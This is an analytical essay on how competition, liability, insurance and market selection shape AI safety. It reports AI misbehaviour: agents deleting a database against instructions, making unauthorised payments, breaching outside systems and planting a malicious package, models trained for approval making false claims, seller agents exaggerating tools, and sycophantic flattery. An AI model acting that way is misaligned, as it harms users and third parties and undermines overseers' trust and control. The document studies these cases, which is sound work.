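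A simple race with the same ingredients reproduces these results. (The equations and numbers are an illustration, not the paper's own.) Each of n firms has resources R and spends a share x on speed and the rest on safety. A firm reaches AGI at a rate Rx, and its AGI is catastrophic with probability x. The winner gets a prize W if there is no catastrophe, while a catastrophe costs every firm D, whoever caused it. Firms discount the future at a rate ρ. If they all choose the same x, none of them gains by changing it when

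ρ[W − 2(W + D)x] + Rx[(n − 1)W(1 − x) − n(W + D)x] = 0

The first bracket reflects the wish to have AGI sooner, and the second the wish to have it before a rival, each net of the added danger. Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth

W(1 − x)/n − Dx

to each firm. Combining the two expressions shows that this value is zero when the number of firms is

n* = 2 + W/D

The arrival of AGI is good for a firm on average when fewer than n* firms compete, and bad when more than n* do. If a firm loses as much from a catastrophe as the prize is worth, n* is three. The table assumes W = D = 100, ρ = 1 and six units of resources for the whole industry.

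| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of catastrophe | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if every firm has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | +67 | 8% |
| 2 | 23% | +16 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | −15 | 29% |

Six firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But once others are trying, each firm keeps racing because winning is worth about 45 to it on average, while a rival's win is worth about −27.

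The last column shows why extra resources reduce the risk in a small industry and increase it in a large one. When every firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner. With two firms, AGI is good for each of them on average, so a shorter wait makes just staying in the race more valuable. A firm can then give up some chance of finishing first in return for more safety. With six firms, AGI is bad for each of them on average, so a shorter wait makes staying in the race less attractive, and each firm puts more into finishing first. At the critical number of firms, a shorter wait doesn't change the value of staying in the race, so extra resources don't change how firms divide their spending.

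Restricting resources such as computing power could make a small industry less safe, according to research reported by UChicago Harris. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Researchers disagree about how the number of firms affects risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens them all beyond some unknown threshold. It finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional ones make the players less reckless. The case for a concentrated industry therefore depends on how the danger arises, which nobody has measured for AI.

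### Whether a shared catastrophe restrains the firms

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a catastrophe that would ruin every firm doesn't make any of them more careful, even if the loss would be huge. If the risk enters every firm's payoff in the same way, it cancels out when a firm decides when to deploy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion for two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger rises slowly with that gap, both firms race. When it rises quickly, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader will pause until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. The prospect of a shared loss restrains the leader because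 pausing reduces the danger. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effect of shared danger with that of the commercial prize. A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if that reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

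nρ + κ(n − 1)π

where κ measures how much a lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is nρ because each of the n labs counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds. A rule that bound every lab would require a reduction of only ρ. With Gan's numbers for three labs, the two thresholds are 8.3% and 0.25% a month.

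| Three labs | Months to get through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for a prize | 18 | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule on speed | 69 | 6% |

In this model, the shared danger therefore strongly restrains labs until there is a prize for speed. However, Gan took the 75% racing risk from a published scenario and chose κ so that racing labs would use half their computing for capability research. If the racing risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The calculation shows how a prize can outweigh a shared danger, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is.

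Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down. Rivals also slow down in Gan's main example, but not by much. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but a common rule would reduce it about four times as much.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. That leaves no computing for customers, but the labs in the model lose nothing because their payoffs exclude revenue from services. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

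### When competition pays for safety

In most industries, competition doesn't drive safety to zero. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for the company responsible.

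A small change to the first race shows the effect of customers. Suppose precautions also make a product more attractive, so a team recovers a share b of the ground it loses by being careful. Its score is then c − (1 − b)s, and its safety level becomes

s = μ/(en(1 − b))

again up to a limit of 1. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 when b = 0. It rises to 0.4 when b = 0.5, and the teams take full precautions when b reaches 0.8. Once b exceeds 1, precautions help a team win, and competition increases safety.

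Safety can be profitable in this way if buyers can observe it, because they will pay more for a safer product and a company that releases a dangerous one will lose its reputation. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI buyers can usually judge safety, since buyers can't inspect a complex model and may have to wait for it to fail. The retailer couldn't learn much about the risk of rare disasters from its trial either.

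Safety work is also profitable if it improves the product. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their databases, for example, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. But it cites signs that developers neglect catastrophic risks, including reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

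The value of b therefore differs between the two senses of "safer". It may be close to 1 for wrong refunds and close to 0 for a rare catastrophe that buyers can't foresee. A developer under competitive pressure could increase its total spending on safety while cutting the part that protects against catastrophes.

A third reason to invest is that one firm's accident can hurt the whole industry, for example by bringing burdensome regulation. Suppose an accident would cost each of five firms $100 million, and one of them could prevent it for $150 million. Prevention would save the industry $500 million but that firm only $100 million, so the firm wouldn't pay for it alone. If the five split the cost, each would pay $30 million to avoid a $100 million loss. Shared losses give firms a reason to cooperate, and Askell and colleagues list them among five conditions that make cooperation more likely.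 The others are trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others break the agreement, and little to gain from breaking it.

The pressure to cut safety is also weaker when being first matters less. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the first firm's research and face less uncertainty about the market and its rules. The race models assume a large reward for being first, so they overestimate the danger if customers can easily switch to a better AI system a few months later.

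### From safety spending to the choice of architecture

Developers in these models choose how much to spend on safety or how fast to go, but not what kind of system to build. A safety level of 0.5 could describe a hastily tested tool or a carefully tested agent, so the models alone don't show that racing favours agents.

That conclusion also assumes that safer architectures make their developers slower or their products less competitive, as precautions do in the models. If an agent is more dangerous than a tool but helps its developer win, choosing the agent is like choosing a lower s. The assumption is often plausible. Askell and colleagues note that the safer a company wants a product to be, the more constraints there are on what it can build, as when the maker of a self-driving car limits its speed for safety. But some safer designs don't have this disadvantage. Salesforce's scripted steps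 made its agents both more predictable and cheaper to run, so a race gives the company no reason to remove them.

The assumption fits best when AI companies use agents to develop their next models. If staff must approve every step of a long experiment, the research takes longer and the company falls behind. A refund agent's autonomy affects the race only indirectly, through revenue.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Such approaches have a higher μ in their model, and doubling μ from 1 to 2 made the two teams in the first example fully safe. But every team in the model has the same μ, whereas a real developer that alone chose a safer but less competitive technology would tend to lose to its rivals.

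## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A developer that chose a safer design when its rivals did not would be at less of a competitive disadvantage if those rivals had to pay for the harm their designs caused. In the condition V − C − λH, the rivals would face a higher λ, the share of harm priced in. Before a loss can affect the next design, someone has to notice it, trace it to the agent and obtain payment. The payment also has to be large enough to make a company change its price or its product.

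### How a loss reaches the company that caused it

Suppose outsiders notice 60% of the losses an agent causes them. For half of the losses they notice, they can show which company's agent was responsible, and they recover half of the amount lost. λ is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. If they noticed every loss, λ would still be only 0.25.

A loss is most likely to influence the choice of system when the victim is the buyer. When a refund agent pays a fraudster, the money comes from the retailer, so λ is 1 for that loss whatever the contract says. But the loss affects the retailer's choice only if the retailer expects it, and the vendor may know much more about the agent's faults than the retailer does. If the contract leaves the whole loss with the retailer, the vendor has little reason to fix a fault until customers find out about it.

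An identifiable third party, such as a shopper whose card the agent charges twice, has no contract with the vendor and can't take their business elsewhere. The victim has to prove what happened, usually from records that the other side holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains how an agent's tool use and written reasoning can help identify the cause of an incident. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer left it unusable. Without a log, the user might have blamed the hardware. Clear records make it easier for victims to win claims against the agent's owner, which gives vendors an incentive to build agents that keep poorer records.

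The process can work for third parties when the facts are simple. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The passenger had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

The public has the weakest position. If an agent costs five million people $2 each, the total is $10 million, but nobody will sue over $2. Class actions can combine small claims, but only if people know they have one. If a risk hasn't yet caused an accident, no victim can sue, so it's up to regulators to act, if the law gives them the power.

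### What followed the incidents of 2025 and 2026

The Replit case shows how quickly a buyer's loss can lead to a change. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, saw the damage almost at once and described it publicly. He later recovered the data, so he lost mostly time. Replit's chief executive apologised, offered a refund and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

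The new default limited the damage the agent could do, but in September 2025 Replit released a version that it said could work on its own for up to 200 minutes. It also announced $250 million in new investment and annualised revenue of about $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year earlier. The incident may have cost Replit some sales, but it didn't stop the company's growth.

The agent incidents OpenAI disclosed mostly harmed or endangered people who weren't its customers. OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaving agents under its own disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had disclosed 19 cases. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

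In one test on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. An owner who noticed the missing money before then would have had little chance of tracing it to a test at OpenAI.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal took almost as long to reach the victim. Government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) give the dates:

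| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency, Services Australia, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

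OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A company that chooses to search this way exposes itself to legal claims it could have avoided by not looking. Penalties for known incidents can therefore discourage companies from searching unless the law also requires them to search and report what they find.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct harm minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Australian taxpayers still had to pay for the agencies' investigation and a government review. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of Parliament and described new internal safeguards. Several Australian experts wanted the company prosecuted, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia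 AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

The case may lead to new law. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations, several of which address the weak points in this case. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents, which would reduce the incentive not to look for them. A third is to consider an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties".

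The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027. The proposed offence doesn't distinguish between agents and tools, but a developer that let an agent run for hours without monitoring it might find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable steps. It is uncertain how much penalties would deter the largest companies. Bot Mutiny reports AI researcher Toby Walsh's view that they are so wealthy that it's "almost impossible to fine them enough".

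OpenAI's most expensive incident seems to have been the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face did not immediately sue. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July.

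A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the lawsuit in September, saying that responding to the breach had diverted its staff and resources. Lotz (2026) explains in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group wants a court order against development practices that let agents cause outside harm. A victory would not compensate Hugging Face, since California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages to private plaintiffs. It could still change how OpenAI builds its systems, because the court could ban some practices outright.

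The clearest consequence for OpenAI was delay. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a pause in part of its training, with the largest planned run still on hold in late August, and "significant cost and delays to frontier research". When developers are competing, lost time can matter more than a fine. But OpenAI imposed the pause on itself, partly because of its next model's capabilities, so the delay doesn't show what a less cautious developer would have to pay under the law. The pause also didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since Forlini describes GPT-6 Astra as its flagship model by mid-October.

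OpenAI mainly changed how it conducts its own research, with more isolation, closer monitoring and training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible. These changes could make later products safer, but they don't give customers a reason to prefer supervised agents.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests, after being told they were in a simulation. One model put a malicious package in a public software repository, which could have harmed people with no connection to Anthropic or the test. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned.

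None of these tests involved a product that a customer was using, so no buyer suffered a loss that would lead it to demand its money back or cancel a contract. A customer could still leave in protest, but a retailer whose refund agent works well has little reason to switch just because a different model harmed someone else in a laboratory test. The companies responded much more because of their own caution, their reputations and pressure from governments than because of ordinary sales.

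### When the harm is larger than the company

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the vendor has. Suppose a vendor with $50 million in assets sells an agent that each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 billion loss. The expected harm is $510,000 a year, almost all of it from the larger loss. But the vendor can pay at most $50 million, so its expected payment is only $15,000 a year, and λ is about 0.03 even if every victim sues and wins.

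A safeguard that prevented the larger accident would save society an average of $500,000 a year and the vendor $5,000. If it cost $100,000 a year, a vendor interested only in profit wouldn't buy it.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it. A company with assets A can pay at most A/L of a loss L. Large AI companies can therefore pay for many accidents that would bankrupt a startup, but even a company worth $500 billion could cover only a tenth of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm doesn't increase what the company pays.

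In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies more for small incidents that reveal a larger danger. Suppose a way of testing agents leads to ten small incidents a year and carries a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. That risk adds $100 million a year to expected harm, so a court would add $10 million to the damages for each small incident. The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster could leave it unable to pay.

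This would suit cases like the Medicare breach, where the direct harm was minor but the behaviour was worrying. However, a court would need a credible estimate of the chance of disaster, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than about nine times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional. If a small incident caused $100,000 of harm, the extra $10 million would be 100 times the harm.

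### How much Character.AI's lawsuits explain

Several families sued Character.AI, which let people talk to chatbots that play characters, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. These cases were easier to attribute than a breach by an unknown agent because a family could find the conversations and knew which company had provided the chatbot, but it is still difficult to prove that the chatbot caused a death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims in one of the cases to proceed. That November the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

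Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It cited both legal and operational problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). In the court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed its lack of cash to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs had contributed, but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

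Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* likewise reports that the company, which had more than $50 million in debt, blamed high development costs for its bankruptcy. A company looking for a buyer has a reason to play down its legal liabilities, and the lawsuits may have done damage beyond legal bills, such as discouraging investors. The restrictions on minors may also have driven away users. Even so, the lawsuits probably only hastened the failure of a business that was already losing too much money. OpenAI also faces legal action over children's safety, including a suit by Texas that Bot Mutiny describes, but remains in business.

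The product stayed on the market despite the bankruptcy. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running, but the accounts of under-18s would not transfer to the buyer. So litigation and regulation seem to have affected who may use the product more than whether it exists.

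The sale also shows how little may be left for victims. A payment of $32 million would cover less than two-thirds of $50 million in debt. If courts awarded another $100 million to injured users and every creditor had equal priority, each would receive about 21 cents per dollar owed. Secured lenders are normally paid first, so the injured users could get less.

Character.AI's chatbots had hardly any autonomy. They wrote messages, and none of the alleged harm required them to make a payment or run code. The company faced legal pressure because the victims were identifiable and the alleged injuries were grave, while agents that broke into other companies' computers led to apologies and an unresolved lawsuit. A developer comparing the two might conclude that emotionally intense products for children are legally risky, but would learn little about the legal risk of autonomy.

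### Liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 will strengthen claims of this kind. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Vendors can't exclude this liability by contract.

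These rules help most with attribution. They also discourage vendors from keeping poor records, since missing evidence could count against them.

The directive has no separate category for autonomous agents, but it requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features. According to its recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A vendor whose agent behaves unexpectedly may therefore face more successful claims than one whose system only drafts answers for a person. This gives vendors a modest, indirect incentive to build predictable systems, but a predictable agent that acts without human approval could benefit as much as a supervised tool.

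The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover businesses' losses, damage to data used for professional purposes or purely financial loss. Replit's customer would probably have had no claim under it for damage to business records. The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic would also be hard to bring under the directive, because they happened during tests and harmed organisations. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025, which leaves many of these cases to national law.

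Lotz reports that a California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Without such a rule, a company might reduce its liability by giving an agent more freedom. The law removes that advantage, but it doesn't make an autonomous design more expensive than a supervised one that causes the same harm.

### Contracts and indemnities

For business customers, the contract often matters more than product-liability law. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays $20,000 a month for its refund agent, the vendor would owe at most $240,000 of a $10 million incident, or 2.4%, and the retailer would bear the rest. The cap is the same whether the agent pays refunds itself or only drafts decisions, so it doesn't encourage the vendor to sell the safer, draft-only version.

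AI companies do offer some indemnities, which are promises to cover legal claims against a customer. The best known, from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. They solve a problem that was discouraging sales, but they don't help a retailer whose agent has emptied an account.

Some terms do distinguish supervised from unsupervised uses. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the output in certain consumer-facing uses, such as legal and medical advice. This requirement directly favours supervision if Anthropic enforces it and the professional reads the output.

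A vendor could go further by offering to cover wrongful payments as long as the retailer keeps a $100 limit switched on. That would give the retailer a financial reason to keep the limit and the vendor a financial reason to make sure it works. Companies that became warier of unreviewed changes in August 2026 might pay for such a promise.

### Insurance

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare, large loss into a regular premium. Many ordinary policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be covering agents without having charged for the risk. The industry has begun to restrict this coverage. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for some professional and management policies.

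When an insurance policy excludes AI, the company that uses the AI bears the loss. This makes a solvent company more careful, but a company with few assets may fail and leave its victims with less than an insurer would have paid. Because these exclusions apply to AI in general, a company can lose cover for a system that drafts refund decisions for a clerk, as well as for one that pays refunds on its own.

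Specialist insurers have started to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it combines with audits and insurance. The standard includes limits on unsafe tool use, so it can distinguish agents with firm restrictions from those without them. It is meant to make agents safer, and doesn't necessarily favour non-agentic tools over them.

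How an insurer sets its premium decides whether cover changes the choice of design. Suppose the retailer from the earlier example pays for all everyday harm and must insure against the rare incident. These figures, in thousands of dollars a month, compare a flat premium with one that matches each system's expected loss:

| | Drafting system | Uncapped agent | Capped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after cost and everyday harm | 30 | 80 | 73 |
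| After a flat premium of 40 | −10 | **40** | 33 |
| After a premium equal to expected rare harm | 25 | −20 | **63** |

The retailer still buys the uncapped agent under the flat premium, but the capped agent is easily the better choice under the matched premium. Competition between insurers should favour matched premiums, because an insurer that can verify the cap could offer the safer retailer a much lower price. But insurers have only a short record of claims to use in pricing risks that no cap limits.

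Insurers also face the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. An insurer that covered 1,000 retailers using the same uncapped agent could owe $10 billion if one fraudulent message worked on all of them. It can protect itself by limiting the total it pays, but the retailers and anyone else the agent harmed would bear any losses above that limit.

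## What happens to safety properties that nobody pays for

When neither the maker nor the buyer pays for a harm, λ is zero and the harm has no direct influence on which designs sell. The safety property that prevents the harm may still change, because customers pay for other properties that are linked to it. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selecting for one also changes the other. For example, breeding dogs for flat faces has also made it harder for them to breathe.

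The size of the side effect depends on how closely the two traits go together. Suppose systems that score one unit higher on a trait x, which customers reward, score b units higher on average on a trait y, which they don't. If new systems inherit this link, a market that raises x by Δx changes y by roughly

Δy = b · Δx

When b is positive, the market improves safety even though buyers don't pay for it. For example, a refund system that quotes the order record in every decision may be both more accurate and easier to audit, so a retailer that pays for accuracy gets easier audits too. When b is negative, the market reduces safety without anyone choosing to.

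### A market that charged for words

The arithmetic agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* are a clear case of the harmful kind. Each run began with 20 agents built on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the instructions given to a model before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters copied one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite the copy's prompt. No agent learned the payment rule or its own results.

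One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them use tokens for free. Another charged one unit per output token and had no fines. In a neutral condition without money, the experimenters removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
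|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. The model solves hard multiplications by writing out the steps, so an agent that writes less makes more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so the market didn't create the link and only determined which agents lasted. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that used 160 tokens survived until its seventeenth. By the end, typical prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included "you think out loud".

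In the neutral condition, where prompts were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this rise isn't statistically significant, but rewriting could account for up to half of the 57-point gain in the accuracy market. In the token market, accuracy fell despite any such drift and ended 57 points below the neutral condition. The evidence that selection caused the fall in the token market is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the whole gain in the accuracy market.

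The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and its token market had an unusually harsh payment rule, since a wrong answer earned as much as a right one. No market priced both traits, but the final averages suggest what might happen in one that did. An accurate agent would pay 443 units for tokens and be wrong 6% of the time, while a silent one would pay 160 and be wrong 90% of the time. The accurate agent would be more profitable if the fine for each mistake were more than about 337 units. Real prices favour accuracy much more. At $15 per million tokens, the extra 283 tokens cost less than half a cent, while a wrong refund costs the retailer $50. Token costs are therefore unlikely to eliminate a property if buyers notice when it's missing, but they could eliminate one that buyers can't see.

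The agents in this experiment couldn't redesign themselves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that when an agent can redesign itself, any safety check built into it becomes one more part to optimise away. This is plausible for a check that uses computing power and brings in no sales, but the paper doesn't show it, because its case studies measure resistance to attackers, not whether competition leads agents to drop their checks.

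### Training models to please an audience

Customers often can't check a sales claim before they buy. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when models are trained to win the approval of such an audience. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

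These are the results of the second method on 1,024 new items per task, with another model checking the messages for false claims:

| Task and model | How often the audience preferred the trained model | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
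| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained models' messages, choosing the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

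Some of these effects are smaller than the relative increases suggest. For Llama's sales pitches, a 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the figures come from different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, at about 32 more false posts in 1,024.

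The exceptions suggest that the link between approval and falsehood depends on the model. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't return a case that wasn't silicone or leave a bad review. The experiment measures what wins approval at first impression, which matters most in markets where customers don't come back.

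### Agents that sell to other agents

The messages in El and Zou's experiment came from models trained for approval. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary commercial models mislead buyers when their only instruction is to get their product chosen. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts to see which of 12 facts, such as a price or a follower count, it could return, which gave them 360 questions per platform. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four others could answer none.

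Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds, with a limit of 300 characters. The seller saw a real output record from its own tool, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyer agents and two platforms.

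In every market, sellers claimed more for their tools than the original descriptions had, including that the tools returned facts they usually failed to return. With four of the five models, the exaggeration stayed mild, and the final descriptions had at most 0.8 claims each that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with about 0.5 in the original Amazon descriptions. Buyers in these 16 markets did about as well as before, and better in 11 of them, because a list of specific facts makes it easier to choose a tool.

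Sellers that ran on the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 4.7 such claims per description on Amazon and copied the wording of the most popular tools. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers mostly picked the first tool listed. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

All the sellers had the same incentive, so the models' own restraint protected the buyers in 16 markets. Nobody there paid for honesty, which shows that a property can survive without being paid for if developers have built it in for other reasons.

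This restraint may not survive if vendors can choose among models. Buyers chose the weakest tools at most 18 times out of 7,200 in any market where sellers used one of the four restrained models, but between 867 and 1,926 times where sellers used Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of these tools, a database of sellers' contact details, couldn't answer any of the questions. Buyers still chose it up to 53 times a round when its agent described it as a product-data tool, and stopped whenever the agent went back to an accurate description. The vendor of a bad tool therefore has a reason to prefer a less honest model. Tang and colleagues didn't put different seller models in the same market, which would have tested this directly.

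In ten-round reruns on Amazon, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return cut the contradicted claims from 3.9 to 0.8 per description and raised buyers' success from 41% to 94%. But the vendor writes the seller's instructions, and most of the benefit of honesty goes to buyers and to vendors of better tools. Tang and colleagues suggest that the store could publish records of what each tool actually returns. Their experiment left out several ways in which customers normally punish exaggeration, because buyers couldn't see vendors' names or usage figures and had no memory of earlier purchases.

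### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

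The update did well on the measures OpenAI used to choose between versions. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users of this version were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

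OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and on Monday the company began to restore an earlier version. The correction was fast because the fault was obvious, users were vocal and OpenAI could bring back the old model in about a day. The complaints were also hard to miss because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

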